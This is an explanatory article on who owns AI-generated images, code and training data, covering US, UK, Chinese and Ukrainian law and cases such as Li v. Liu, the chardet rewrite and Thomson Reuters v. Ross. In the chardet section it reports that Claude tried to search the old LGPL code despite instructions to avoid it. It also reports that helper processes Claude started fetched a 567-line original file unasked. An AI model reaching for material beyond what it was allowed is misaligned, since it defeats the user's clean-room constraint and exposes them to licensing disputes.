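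The rule might also reward token edits by deterring some people from copying the unprotected parts of an image. An owner who adds a few boats gets a certificate, which creates a legal presumption that the copyright is valid. The Office would reply, correctly, that trivial changes do not qualify and that the registration covers only the new material. But its own treatment of Allen's retouching shows how difficult it can be to say which edits qualify, and a cautious publisher may pay for the whole picture rather than find out which parts are free to copy.

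All of this assumes that applicants admit to using AI. Guidance the Office issued in March 2023, six months after Allen applied, spelled out their duty to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial in amount. They describe the material briefly in the form's "Limitation of Claim" section, and need not name the tools or say what proportion each produced. The underlying duty is older than AI, and also requires someone registering a translation or a new edition of an old novel to exclude the original text.

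But the Office handles about half a million applications a year and learned about Allen's methods because his prize had made the news. Allen complained that examiners often cannot tell whether an artist used AI, which makes the process arbitrary. An applicant who doesn't mention using AI will often get a certificate for the whole picture, while one who discloses it gets less.

The government's lawyers pointed out that concealing the use of AI carries a risk later. In 2023 a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude somebody else's work, so a defendant in an infringement suit has good reason to investigate how the plaintiff made the picture. That deters people who expect to go to court. It is much less of a deterrent to those who only want a certificate to show to a website or a small seller, who will probably take the image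 down without asking how it was made. The duty to disclose is easy to meet because the disclaimer is brief, but a note that a picture contains AI-generated artwork does not tell the public which parts they may copy.

### What Judge Martínez has to decide

A ruling would probably be the first to directly address how much creative direction makes a person the author of AI output, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*. Allen sought to register the whole picture, so in the Office's view the refusal stands if more than a trivial part of it came from Midjourney, even if he authored other parts. The government's lawyers noted that his motion hardly mentions the disclaimer and asked the judge to treat the point as conceded.

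Much may depend on whether the judge treats the dispute as one of fact or of law. Courts defer to an agency's findings of fact but, since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, must decide for themselves what a statute means. How Midjourney responds to prompts is a question of fact, and considerable evidence supports the Office's finding. What a person must do to be an "author" is a question of law, so Allen can ask the judge to decide it afresh. The Office believes judges have no power to order a registration, so if Allen wins, it expects the court to send his application back for reconsideration.

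## Section 9(3) and Li v. Liu: laws that give generated works an owner

Allen would probably have had an easier time in Britain, where a work can have an owner even if no human created it. Section 9(3) of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* covers any literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work that is computer-generated, which the Act defines as having no human author. The author "shall be taken to be" whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating the work. The copyright lasts 50 years from the work's creation, instead of the author's life plus 70 years, and nobody has a right to be credited as its author.

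The words "shall be taken to be" signal a legal fiction, much as "is considered the author" does in the American rule on works made for hire. But section 9(3) covers works with no human authorship to pass on, and it gives the rights to someone the Act does not regard as the creator.

Lord Young, then trade secretary, called the bill the first copyright legislation in the world to deal specifically with AI, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers wanted companies to invest in AI with confidence. They also had in mind weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems, programs that applied rules supplied by specialists. This material was valuable, but it was unclear whether copyright covered it.

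### An original work with no author

Hardly anyone has relied on the provision in court. Lawyers usually cite *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games*, a dispute about coin-operated video games based on pool. Nova claimed that two rival games had copied its own game's on-screen pictures, which the program assembled during play. In 2006 the High Court held that, if the pictures were computer-generated, their author was the programmer, who had devised the look of the game's elements and written the rules for combining them, and not the player, who had only played the game. Nova still lost, both there and on appeal the following year, because its rivals had taken only general ideas.

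It is unclear how the ruling applies to image generators. Like the player, a user leaves the drawing to somebody else's software, but she asks for a particular picture, which the player does not. The UK government thinks the author will usually be the person who entered the prompt. That seems right for most pictures, though a judge could also decide that the author is the company that built and runs the system.

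Section 9(3) is also puzzling because it applies only to original works, and the test for originality has changed. In 1988 British courts asked little more than whether the author had put in some skill and labour without copying. They have since adopted a test from European law, which the Court of Appeal applied again in 2023, that requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation and reflect that person's creative choices. A picture that meets this test has a human author, so section 9(3) does not apply, while a picture that fails it is not original and has no copyright for anyone to own.

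In *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works*, the legal scholar Patrick Goold (2021) asked how section 9(3) fits with originality and whether anything justifies it. After the 2023 ruling, he called the provision "either meaningless or lacking justification". The government thinks a court would be unlikely to hold that section 9(3) can never apply, because Parliament plainly meant it to do something. No British judge has yet had to decide the question, but one could make the section workable by asking only whether the work copies an earlier one, which is close to how the Indian Registrar found Thaler's picture original.

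### The proposal to repeal it

In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on whether to keep, clarify or remove copyright protection for computer-generated works. It preferred removal unless people produced enough evidence that the protection did some good, and few did. Of those who answered the online questions on the subject, 78% opposed keeping the protection. Many of them came from the creative industries, but AI companies hardly defended it either. OpenAI said removal would not affect it because it claims no copyright in what its systems generate. However, 41% of those who answered a question about their own organisation expected removal to do it some harm, and the most common written complaint was that removal would cause confusion.

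The government's March 2026 report proposed removing the protection "in the absence of evidence of its ongoing value", while continuing to monitor how people use it. *Opted out* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, said the report contained no concrete policy decisions and predicted more information-gathering on computer-generated works. Section 9(3) remains in force until Parliament repeals it.

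Repeal would have the odd result that a company could stop people copying a recording of a song its software had generated, but not the cover picture the software had generated to go with it. British law protects films and sound recordings as investments, whether or not anyone was creative, so a recording of birdsong has an owner, and a recording generated by AI would too. The picture would be protected only if a person had made creative choices in it, as with any other artistic work.

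### Four images and a poem

China has no statute like section 9(3), so its judges must decide whether the person using the software is an author in the ordinary sense. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court held that the user was.

In February 2023 Li used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, to make a portrait of a woman in evening light. Li installed a ready-made package and two models that other people had shared, one for realistic Asian faces. The prompt described a highly realistic colour photograph with reddish-brown plaits, dreamy black eyes, golden-hour light and film grain. Li added a much longer negative prompt, a list of things to leave out such as cartoons and badly drawn hands, and copied nearly all of it from an online forum. Li also chose several settings, including the picture's height and the seed, a number that fixes the random starting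 point.

That produced a first image. Li turned down the influence of one of the models and got a second, then changed the seed by one and got a third. For the fourth, Li added words asking for a shy, elegant look, a cool pose and a gaze towards the camera. Li posted it on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, with the tag "AI illustration". Four days later Liu used the image, without the watermark that carried Li's account number, to illustrate a poem on another platform.

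The judges accepted that the model had "drawn" most of the lines and colours, but they found Li's personal expression in how Li planned the figure, chose and ordered the prompts, adjusted the settings, and selected the final image. At the hearing, Li changed individual prompts and settings and got different pictures, so the judges concluded that the image was not a mechanical result that anybody would have reached. They compared the software to a camera, which also spares people the work of drawing but still leaves the photographer as the author. They thought protection would encourage more people to create with new tools.

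The court in Li v. Liu also considered the comparison with a commissioned painting. It reasoned that a client who commissions a painting is not its author, because the painter has a will of her own and puts her own judgement into the work. A model, by contrast, has no will and is not a person in law. The court found that the model's designers had only made a tool, and their licence claimed no rights in the output, so nobody else had a competing claim to authorship. The U.S. Copyright Office uses the same comparison against Allen, but concludes that his picture has no author.

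The lack of a rival claimant does not show that Li decided how the picture looks, and there is fairly little evidence that Li did. Only three changes separate the first image from the last, and one was to the seed, a random number. Changing that number by one expresses no taste, yet it also changed the picture, so a different picture doesn't prove that the input behind it was creative. Allen made far more attempts and, in the Copyright Office's view, owns nothing that Midjourney generated. The best defence of the Beijing ruling is that Li decided at least as much as someone who takes a snapshot with a phone.

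The judges ordered Liu to publish an apology for at least 24 hours and to pay Li 500 yuan, about $70. Li had asked for 5,000. Liu had shown the judges an online listing that offered more than 12,000 generated pictures for 9.9 yuan, but they were not satisfied that those pictures were comparable to Li's. Chinese law sets 500 yuan as the minimum award when none of the loss, the infringer's profit or a licence fee can readily be calculated.

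### Later rulings that demand proof

Other Chinese courts at first reasoned in the same way. In 2025 a court in Changshu protected a picture of half a heart, and *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) called this the second such ruling in China. A court in Wuhan's East Lake district also sided with the user, according to the legal guide *Intellectual Property 2026* (Chambers, 2026).

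A Chinese court first refused to protect AI-generated pictures on 19 March 2025, according to China Law Insight. A designer named Feng had used Midjourney to make three pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs. She posted them with her prompt, which asked for a jelly texture, a cute pink butterfly shape and a light background, hoping to interest furniture makers (Technology's Legal Edge, *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright*, 2025). She later sued a company over similar chairs. The court in Zhangjiagang found too little original authorship in the pictures and also refused to protect the prompt. The same Chambers guide explains that claimants in Feng's position need records showing their own aesthetic choices, and that failing to reproduce a picture from the same prompt counts against them. Accounts conflict over whether an appeal followed.

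In September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court, which had decided *Li v. Liu*, rejected a claim for lack of such records. SLW's *Beijing Internet Court requires evidence of creative effort to claim copyright protection* reports that a content creator called Zhou posted a picture of a crystal cat pendant in a group chat and then found a former business partner using it. The judges said that a claimant must explain the creative thinking behind a picture, the commands entered, and how he or she selected and changed the results. Zhou could not do this, and lost again on appeal.

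This makes ownership depend partly on record-keeping. Two people could make the same picture with the same care, and only the one who kept the files would own it. Courts ordinarily expect claimants to prove their claims, and saving a prompt is easy. But Li had run Stable Diffusion on settings, including the seed, that could be repeated exactly in front of the judges, while someone who used an online service may find that the company has replaced the model by the time of the trial.

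A third dispute concerned only the prompts. The claimant had written six sets of them for Midjourney, asking for jellyfish, koi, mushrooms and other subjects in the style of the Art Nouveau artist Alphonse Mucha. Another account had entered identical prompts and generated similar pictures, according to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026). In November 2025 the Shanghai court held that such lists of features were only ideas. The ruling fits the distinction between idea and expression well enough, but it is harder to reconcile with *Li v. Liu*, where the choice and order of similar words helped to make Li an author.

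Creators have fared better with longer works. Rouse's *China Court Decision On AI Copyright Creation And Copying* (2026) reported that a court in Guangzhou had sentenced two people for recording and reselling more than 1,700 AI-made short dramas, reasoning that the dramas had taken significant human effort. In Wuhan, a company used AI to help make a 47-episode drama lasting about an hour in total. A day after its release, another company posted all of it under a new title, with advertisements. The court held the second company liable, according to the television programme Jingshi Zhibo in *Verdict in Hubei's First AI Short-Drama Copyright Case* (2026).

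China's highest court left the question open in September 2026, when it published general guidance on disputes about AI. Its drafters listed three conditions for a work (human creation, originality and a definite form of expression) and reported deep disagreement over whether AI output can meet them. *Supreme People's Court Clarifies Rules for AI Intellectual Property Cases* (An, 2026) reports that they also said no country had yet laid down a rule, though section 9(3) is one. For now, the court plans to guide judges with selected cases and answers to their questions, according to *Technology Is Not an Exemption Card* (2026) in the People's Court Daily, the court system's own newspaper. No ruling described here binds courts elsewhere in China.

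### One picture in four countries

A Ukrainian copyright law that came into force in January 2023 created a separate right for "non-original objects generated by a computer program", meaning output that differs from existing objects of the kind and that no person directly took part in generating. The right belongs to those who own or lawfully use the program, but it does not make them authors, and it ends after 25 years. If a person created the work using a computer as a tool, ordinary copyright applies instead.

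Suppose a baker types one sentence into an image generator, asking for a fox carrying a loaf through the snow. She prints the first result on her bags, and a rival bakery copies the image.

| Country | Who owns the picture | For how long | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nobody | – | Little, for a single short prompt |
| Britain | Probably the baker, who arranged for its creation | 50 years | Whether the picture is original |
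| China | Probably nobody | – | She might own it after several rounds of changes, with records to prove them |
| Ukraine | The baker, as a lawful user, or the software's owner | 25 years | Which of them, if their contract does not say |

Each country applies its own law to copying on its territory. The rival could print and sell the bags in Ohio without permission, but could be sued for selling them in Leeds. If the baker had worked as Li did and kept a full record, she might own the picture in China for her lifetime plus 50 years, which is longer than either Britain or Ukraine protects a picture with no human author.

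### Whether an owner is worth having

One reason to give generated works an owner is to encourage investment. The Wuhan drama is the most persuasive example, because someone spent money on an hour of television and a competitor took all of it the next day. But the people who made it contributed enough to be authors, so it did not need a rule like section 9(3), and in Britain it would also be protected as a film. The rule mostly affects works that nobody put much into. Lord Young's argument had some force when a computer-made weather map was expensive, but database rights now cover much of that material, and a generated picture costs almost nothing. The UK government also pointed out that the United States and China have no such rule and attract more AI investment than Britain.

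Certainty is a better reason to give generated works an owner. Section 9(3) should spare people from arguing about whether a prompt was creative. A buyer should know whom to ask for a licence, and a small business whose competitor takes its logo should not need three years of saved prompts. But the provision has not provided this certainty. After nearly four decades, it is still unclear whether any work can satisfy it and whether the user or the software company has the first claim. A rule that nobody owns generated works would be just as certain and much easier to apply, although it would leave the baker with only whatever protection trade mark law offers against her rival.

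The main danger of giving generated works an owner is that a company could generate a million pictures, publish them, search the web for copies and demand payment. It would have to prove copying, and in Britain a court would probably award little more than a modest licence fee. But China has a minimum award, so a hundred successful claims there would bring in at least 50,000 yuan, for pictures that cost almost nothing to make. Requiring records deters this to some extent, but software can log every prompt and seed automatically, so the rule may be harder on casual users like Zhou than on someone who planned to sue from the start.

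Chinese scholars disagree about how serious this is. In *The Status of AI-Generated Content in Copyright Law* (2024), Li Yang and Xing Hetong dismissed the fear that too many owners would block one another. They wanted judges to assess generated pictures by the result, as they do photographs, and to treat prompts only as supporting evidence. In *On Realising the Functions of Copyright Law in the Age of AI* (2026), Wan Yong and Li Yalan replied to this general line of thought, arguing that copyright only has to let the AI industry operate normally. They argued that adding incentives for the industry would turn copyright into industrial policy and discourage people who create without AI. They also argued that an elaborate prompt does not guarantee an original picture.

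The evidence so far favors Wan and Li's position, at least for single pictures. The British consultation found almost no one who depended on section 9(3). If a legislature still wants to help the baker, Ukraine's approach is more honest, because no one has to pretend that she is an author. But its 25-year term is long for something that took one sentence to make, and some respondents to the British consultation suggested two to ten years.

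## The chardet rewrite: AI-written code and open-source licences

Open-source programmers publish their source code, the text they write and edit, and let other people use and change it under a licence. They often depend on owning the code, because copyright lets them attach conditions to the licence. If nobody owns the code, anyone may already copy it, so there is nothing to license and no way to enforce the conditions.

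The MIT licence, a "permissive" one, requires people who pass on the code to include the copyright notice and licence text, and little else. Under a "copyleft" licence, anyone who distributes a changed version must do so under the same licence, so a company cannot improve the code and sell the result as a closed product. The GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL) is a milder copyleft licence, often used for libraries, which are packages of code that other programs use. A closed program may use an LGPL library, but changed versions of the library itself must stay under the LGPL.

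### A rewrite in five days

chardet is a Python library that works out which character encoding a file uses, meaning the scheme that turns its bytes into letters. Programmers download it more than 130 million times a month. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, having adapted it from a detector written for the Mozilla browser. He withdrew from the internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet since 2012. In 2015 Python's developers considered adding it to the standard library, which comes with every copy of the language, but the LGPL stood in the way. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, quotes Blanchard lamenting in 2021 that "we don't really have a way to relicense it".

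In February 2026 Blanchard gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a list of requirements, told it not to use any LGPL code, and had it write a new version of chardet in an empty repository. The rewrite took five days. Version 7.0.0 came out on 2 March, and the release note in chardet's *Changelog* (2026) called it a "ground-up, MIT-licensed rewrite" that was 41 times faster than the previous version.

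Two days later Pilgrim reappeared on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, with a complaint headed "No right to relicense this project". Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation*, reproduces the exchange. Pilgrim argued that a modified version of LGPL code has to stay under the LGPL. He said that calling it a complete rewrite made no difference, because the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the original, and that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights. Blanchard admitted the exposure but answered that what mattered was whether the new code derived from the old, and that he could settle this by comparing the two.

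### Why clean rooms were thought safe

Pilgrim was appealing to a method that software companies have used for decades. In 1982 Compaq wanted to build computers compatible with IBM's, so it needed its own version of the BIOS, the built-in program that starts the machine. One team of engineers studied IBM's program and wrote a specification of what it did. A second team wrote a new program from the specification without seeing IBM's code.

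Copyright does not cover the job a program does, so the specification could describe that job. It also allows independent creation, so engineers who have never seen a program cannot infringe its copyright, even if some of their lines match. A clean room provides evidence of independent creation, but the law does not require one. A programmer who has seen the original can still write a lawful replacement, though he will find it harder to explain any resemblance as coincidence.

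Blanchard, in *chardet rewrite controversy*, concedes that he had only an approximation. He wrote the specification after more than a decade with the old code, and Claude's training data included that code too. When he asked Claude to describe the old chardet without looking anything up, it produced a detailed account of the main components and how they worked together. It also left out several components, got a formula wrong and invented names for things that had none in the original. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, an analysis by a lawyer who specialises in open source, suggests that AI can help by standing as a neutral actor between the person who knows the old code and the new program. Claude was neutral in having no stake in the outcome, but a model trained on the original can't play the part of Compaq's second team. (Whether the weights of such a model contain a copy is a separate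 dispute, which courts have taken up in *Getty* and *GEMA*.)

Claude also opened some of the old files during the work, and Blanchard published the logs. He refused its first attempts to search his copy of the old project. Later he directed it to a few files he had written almost entirely himself. Then, on 27 February, helper processes Claude had started fetched an entire 567-line file from the old detector, without his asking, to check how some settings behaved. The new detection engine was finished by then.

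Blanchard points out that the project's history attributes 510 of those lines to him and 32 to Pilgrim. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the history shows who last changed each line, and someone can rewrite every line of a file while keeping the original author's structure. Blanchard acknowledges that the file contains design patterns from Mozilla, but his better argument is that the new engine does not contain them.

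### Does the old licence still apply?

Because access is so clear, the dispute depends on what the new code took from the old. American courts generally follow a method from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). The judge breaks a program into levels, from its overall structure to individual lines, and removes whatever copyright does not protect, such as ideas, standard techniques and anything the task requires. The judge then compares only what remains with the other program.

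Blanchard ran JPlag, a tool that universities use to catch students copying code. Comparing versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 as whole projects, it found an average similarity of 0.04% and a maximum of 1.30%. Most earlier releases were more than 80% similar to the release before them. A second tool, Copydetect, compared the two versions file by file. Its highest match was 59%, for a three-line file of a kind found in any Python package. But Corbet notes that an AI system can easily rewrite code in a style that such tools will not recognise. If Claude had translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, the similarity would have been low, but most people would still have called the result derived. Similarly, a French translation of an English novel shares almost no words with the original but still needs the novelist's permission.

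The new program's design is a better answer to that objection than the percentages are. The old chardet ran dozens of small detectors in parallel, each keeping a score for its own encoding, and picked the encoding with the highest score. The new one passes the file through 12 stages in sequence, each of which either identifies the encoding or shortens the list of candidates. A translation would have kept the old arrangement. Blanchard also looked at encoding detectors from Google, IBM and Firefox and found that they used many of the same basic techniques as his, which suggests that the task requires them. He has an obvious interest in the result, but anyone can check it against the transcripts and the code.

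Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, wrote that he saw no basis for requiring version 7.0.0 to carry that licence, because nobody, including Pilgrim, had pointed to protected expression that survived in it. Meeker thinks this is probably right. *You never actually own a project*, an essay on the dispute, sides with Pilgrim and argues that nothing Blanchard did with Claude could give him the right to relicense the codebase. That would be true if 7.0.0 is a modified version of the earlier code, but if it is a different program, Blanchard didn't need Pilgrim's permission, because people only need a licence for what they copy.

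Blanchard did deliberately keep the public interface, meaning the names of the functions and settings that other programs use to call chardet. He cites *Google v. Oracle*. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of Java declarations, which name functions and specify how to call them, so that programmers could use familiar commands when writing for Android phones. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that this was fair use, but it only assumed for the sake of argument that copyright covered the declarations, and so left open whether anyone can own an interface. The ruling also depended on Google having built something new for smartphones, whereas chardet 7 replaces chardet 6 for the same users. Blanchard's stronger argument is that his interface consists of a handful of names, most of them purely functional.

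### A new licence that may bind no one

Even if Blanchard is right about the old code, he may not own the copyright in much of the new code. He told Pilgrim that he "did not write the code by hand" but had been deeply involved in designing and reviewing it. Under the approach the Copyright Office took to Allen's picture, he would not be the author of wording that his design left to Claude. He may own lines he edited himself, and perhaps the way he selected and arranged the parts.

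On 24 March he replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which has no conditions, and applied it to every 7.x release. He explained that this avoided the question of whether anyone can own AI-generated code. The chardet changelog now describes even version 7.0.0 as a "0BSD-licensed rewrite". He gave up little by the change, mainly the right to insist on a notice. One reader commented beneath Corbet's article that a maintainer who is happy with MIT will hardly care if the code is in the public domain, but someone who wants copyleft needs the copyright.

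The AI rewrite may therefore be free of the original program's copyleft conditions, and it may also have no owner who can impose new ones, because copyright requires a human author.

Suppose Ruth writes a library for reading old spreadsheets and releases it under a copyleft licence. A company has an AI system rewrite it over a weekend with a different structure, and none of Ruth's protected expression survives. The company can sell the new library in a closed product and owes Ruth nothing. It then publishes the code under a copyleft licence, hoping that competitors will share their improvements. A rival uses the code in a closed product instead. The company has the same complaint as Ruth, but it can't enforce its licence either, because no person wrote the code and so it has no copyright.

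If the rewrite were sloppier and kept the distinctive structure of Ruth's library, Ruth could enforce her copyright against both the company and the rival, but the company would still own nothing that the AI wrote. A better rewrite, which doesn't keep that structure, may leave nobody able to enforce a licence. Ruth could also create this problem for herself. If she asks an AI system to rewrite the whole library and releases the result under her old licence, she may be unable to enforce that licence on the new version, although she would keep her copyright in the version she wrote by hand.

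The best defence of the first result is that free software was built on it. The GNU project, which produced the LGPL, began by reimplementing the UNIX operating system. Also, if the first person to write an encoding detector could forbid all others, copyright would protect what software does. A defence of the second result is that the public gets useful code that anybody may copy. Critics of both results say that copyleft always relied partly on the effort of rewriting. Blanchard calls this concern "legitimate" and thinks the job would have taken him months by hand.

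Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026) announces "the end of copyright for all software". Meeker is more sceptical that many people will rewrite software only to escape a licence, because a rewrite has to win users' trust and its owners must maintain it alone, which usually costs more than complying. But AI is reducing that cost too. The chardet changelog marks changes that Blanchard and other contributors made "via Claude", including every change listed for version 7.6.0, released in August.

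### What still protects AI-written code

The same questions arise with commercial software. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes ArtCraft, a free suite whose developer, Brandon Thomas, reportedly used Claude to help recreate seven of Adobe's applications, including Photoshop. The project calls its programs clean-room reimplementations, built from public specifications and from watching how Adobe's software behaves. It is unclear how much of the code Claude generated. Adobe keeps its source code private, so Claude is less likely to have trained on it than on chardet's. If so, Adobe's software is easier to imitate lawfully than chardet, because chardet's volunteers published their code.

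According to Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*, companies that use AI to write their code are documenting what their engineers contribute, keeping people involved in high-value projects and relying more on trade secrets. Trade secret law protects valuable information that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep confidential, whether or not a human wrote it. It suits code that runs only on a company's own servers, but it is useless to open-source projects, whose code is public. It also does not stop a rival who works out what a program does by using it. Human edits add only a little copyright protection, because correcting a few lines of a large generated program leaves most of it free to copy.

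Contracts can also cover code that nobody owns, but they bind only people who agree to them. One of the questions left in *Doe v. GitHub* is how far an open-source licence works as a contract. Programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI in 2022 over Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public code that GitHub hosts. They alleged that it sometimes reproduced their code almost word for word, without the notices their licences required.

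The programmers' main claim relied on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids removing or altering information such as an author's name or licence terms. On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of that claim in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026). It reasoned that Copilot creates new works that never had a notice, rather than stripping one from an existing copy. The court declined to consider a second theory, about the input to the system, because the programmers had forfeited it.

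The result is odd because a person who copies a function and deletes the author's name may break the law, while Copilot can apparently supply the same function without the name and not violate this section. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), by a technology trade group that supported GitHub in court, defends the ruling by arguing that the section targets the removal of notices and creates no duty to label every work that resembles another. It accepts that close resemblance can still help prove that somebody removed a notice. Ordinary infringement law also remains available against copying, but the programmers' remaining claims do not include it, and it is an indirect remedy for volunteers who asked only for credit.

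Two contract claims are left. An earlier ruling let the programmers argue that the defendants had breached open-source licences, as the National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* reported. Defendants in such cases often reply that federal copyright law overrides a contract claim that only repeats a copyright claim. Reddit, which sued Anthropic for allegedly taking its users' posts to train Claude, overcame that argument in March 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring reported that a federal judge sent Reddit's contract and other claims back to a state court. Even if the programmers succeed, the company that rewrote Ruth's library would still have to show that its rival had agreed to the licence, and the rival may have got the code from somebody else.

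## Thomson Reuters v. Ross: a search tool that output only public-domain text

Pilgrim objected to the code that Claude wrote, not to Claude's learning from his code. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, by contrast sued over AI training. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had used summaries by Westlaw's editors to train a search tool for lawyers. The tool showed its users only passages from court opinions, which anyone may copy. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, nevertheless held that the summaries were protected and that Ross's use of them was not fair. This was the first US appeals court ruling on fair use in AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

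### From headnote to training memo

Nobody owns the text of an American judge's opinion, so legal publishers compete partly on what they add to it. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in an opinion. The headnotes appear above the opinion, and each links to the passage it summarises.

According to Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, three students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering an IBM competition with an idea for legal research without keyword searches. A lawyer typed a question in plain language, and Ross's tool searched about ten million judicial opinions and returned passages that answered it. The tool was not a generative system, because it wrote no text of its own.

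To train the tool to recognise a good answer, Ross first needed questions already matched with answers. It asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then turned to a company, LegalEase, whose lawyers wrote about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. LegalEase had told them not to simply copy and paste. Ross converted the memos into numerical data and trained the tool on them.

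In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2025), the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, could not show the real headnotes and memo questions because they were under seal, so he made up an example from a sentence in the Supreme Court's *Feist* opinion. That sentence defines originality in 37 words. His headnote uses 18 words, all but four of which appear in the Court's sentence. His memo question is the headnote with "Does" in front and "means" changed to "mean".

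Thomson Reuters accused Ross of using 21,787 headnotes. Bibas ruled on 2,830 of them. For those, Ross's own expert had reported that the questions closely resembled the headnotes but the headnotes differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas compared them one by one and found that Ross had infringed 2,243, though a jury still had to decide whether some of the copyrights had expired. He left the rest for trial.

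### Who can own a summary of the law

On appeal, Ross asked whether anyone can own a short quotation or paraphrase of a judge's ruling, according to *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a page tracking the case on the site ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The answer was not obvious, because Westlaw gives its editors little freedom. Their headnotes must include only the essential facts, keep to 800 characters where possible and generally follow the court's language, but must also make sense to someone who has not read the opinion.

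The appeals court found enough creativity in the choices that remained. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the judges noted that an editor has to choose the legal issue for each headnote, decide how much of the case's facts and reasoning to include, and find wording that is both accurate and short. Those decisions showed the minimal "creative spark" that *Feist* requires. In 1888 the Supreme Court had held that nobody could own judges' opinions, but in another case that year it accepted that the reporter of the Illinois Supreme Court's decisions could own the headnotes he had written for them.

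Bibas had gone further, comparing an editor to a sculptor, who makes a protected work by deciding which parts of a block of marble to cut away. By this reasoning, even a headnote that quotes an opinion word for word is original, because the editor chose which words mattered. That seems too broad. Someone who picks out the best line of a Shakespeare play exercises judgement but does not become the line's author. Under *Feist*, a compiler can own an original selection of many quotations without owning any of them. The analogy made little difference to the outcome, because Bibas did not grant judgment on any headnote that copied an opinion word for word.

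The more serious objection is merger. When an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways, owning the words would amount to owning the idea, so courts say that the two have merged and refuse protection. In 1967 a federal appeals court refused to protect a rule for entering a sweepstakes, reasoning that a few people could otherwise copyright every possible wording and so control the contest.

A brief supporting Ross, *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025), argued that merger prevented anyone from owning an individual headnote. The Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors who want their work to reach a wide public, thinks the appeals court should have accepted this argument, because no one should own the wording of a point that can be stated in only a few ways. Its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says the judges were "getting merger doctrine spectacularly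 wrong".

Bibas had rejected the merger defence in two sentences, saying that there are many ways to express a point of law. Whether that is true depends on how precisely one defines the point. There are many ways to explain roughly what *Feist* decided, but far fewer to state its test of originality accurately in one sentence. Replacing "minimal degree of creativity" with a livelier phrase may change the test, so most good headnotes on it would look alike.

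The criticism is persuasive for a headnote like the one in Bibas's example, but less so for the 2,243 headnotes on which he granted judgment, because he did so only where the headnote's wording closely tracked the question but not the opinion. If the judge who wrote the opinion and the editor who wrote the headnote put the same point quite differently, there were at least two ways to say it. Under the test Bibas applied, the headnote in his example might well have gone to a jury.

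Two other rules limit Thomson Reuters's rights. Bibas accepted that the less protectable expression a work contains, the closer a copy must be to infringe. And a rival editor who works only from the opinion can publish a nearly identical sentence, because independent creation does not infringe. She might have trouble proving that she worked independently, though, because many American lawyers can use Westlaw, which makes access easy to show, and two accurate summaries of the same passage will resemble each other anyway.

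### Why the use was not fair

Ross also argued that its copying was fair use even if copyright protected the headnotes. It had copied them at an intermediate step, to produce numerical data about how legal words relate to one another, and no headnote appeared in the product.

Courts have accepted this kind of argument before. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade, a games company, copied the code in Sega's games to learn what a cartridge needed to run on Sega's console, then wrote its own games. The Ninth Circuit held that the copying was fair use. Bibas gave two reasons for treating Ross differently. Computer code mainly serves a function, while headnotes are prose. Accolade also had no other way to reach the unprotected parts of Sega's program, whereas Ross could have paid lawyers to write questions directly from the judicial opinions.

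The second reason is much stronger than the first. Ross copied text to feed a computer program, so it is unclear why it should matter that the text was prose. But Ross clearly did not need the headnotes. LegalEase was already being paid to write questions, and its writers used the headnotes because they made the job easier. The case therefore offers little guidance on developers who cannot build a system without copying protected works.

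Bibas looked instead to *Warhol*, under which courts consider whether the new use has substantially the same purpose as the original. Westlaw uses headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a tool that did the same job. The appeals court agreed. In a passage that TechSpot quotes, Montgomery-Reeves acknowledged that training an AI program "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use", but the court found the use "minimally transformative at best".

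Ross had also made its commercial aims clear. It ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw at prices "in line with" Westlaw's, its executives hoped it would be a substitute, and some law firms switched. On appeal, Ross claimed that its use of the headnotes had increased access to justice, as reported in Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ*. Its pricing weakens that claim, because a tool that costs about as much as Westlaw does little for people who cannot afford Westlaw.

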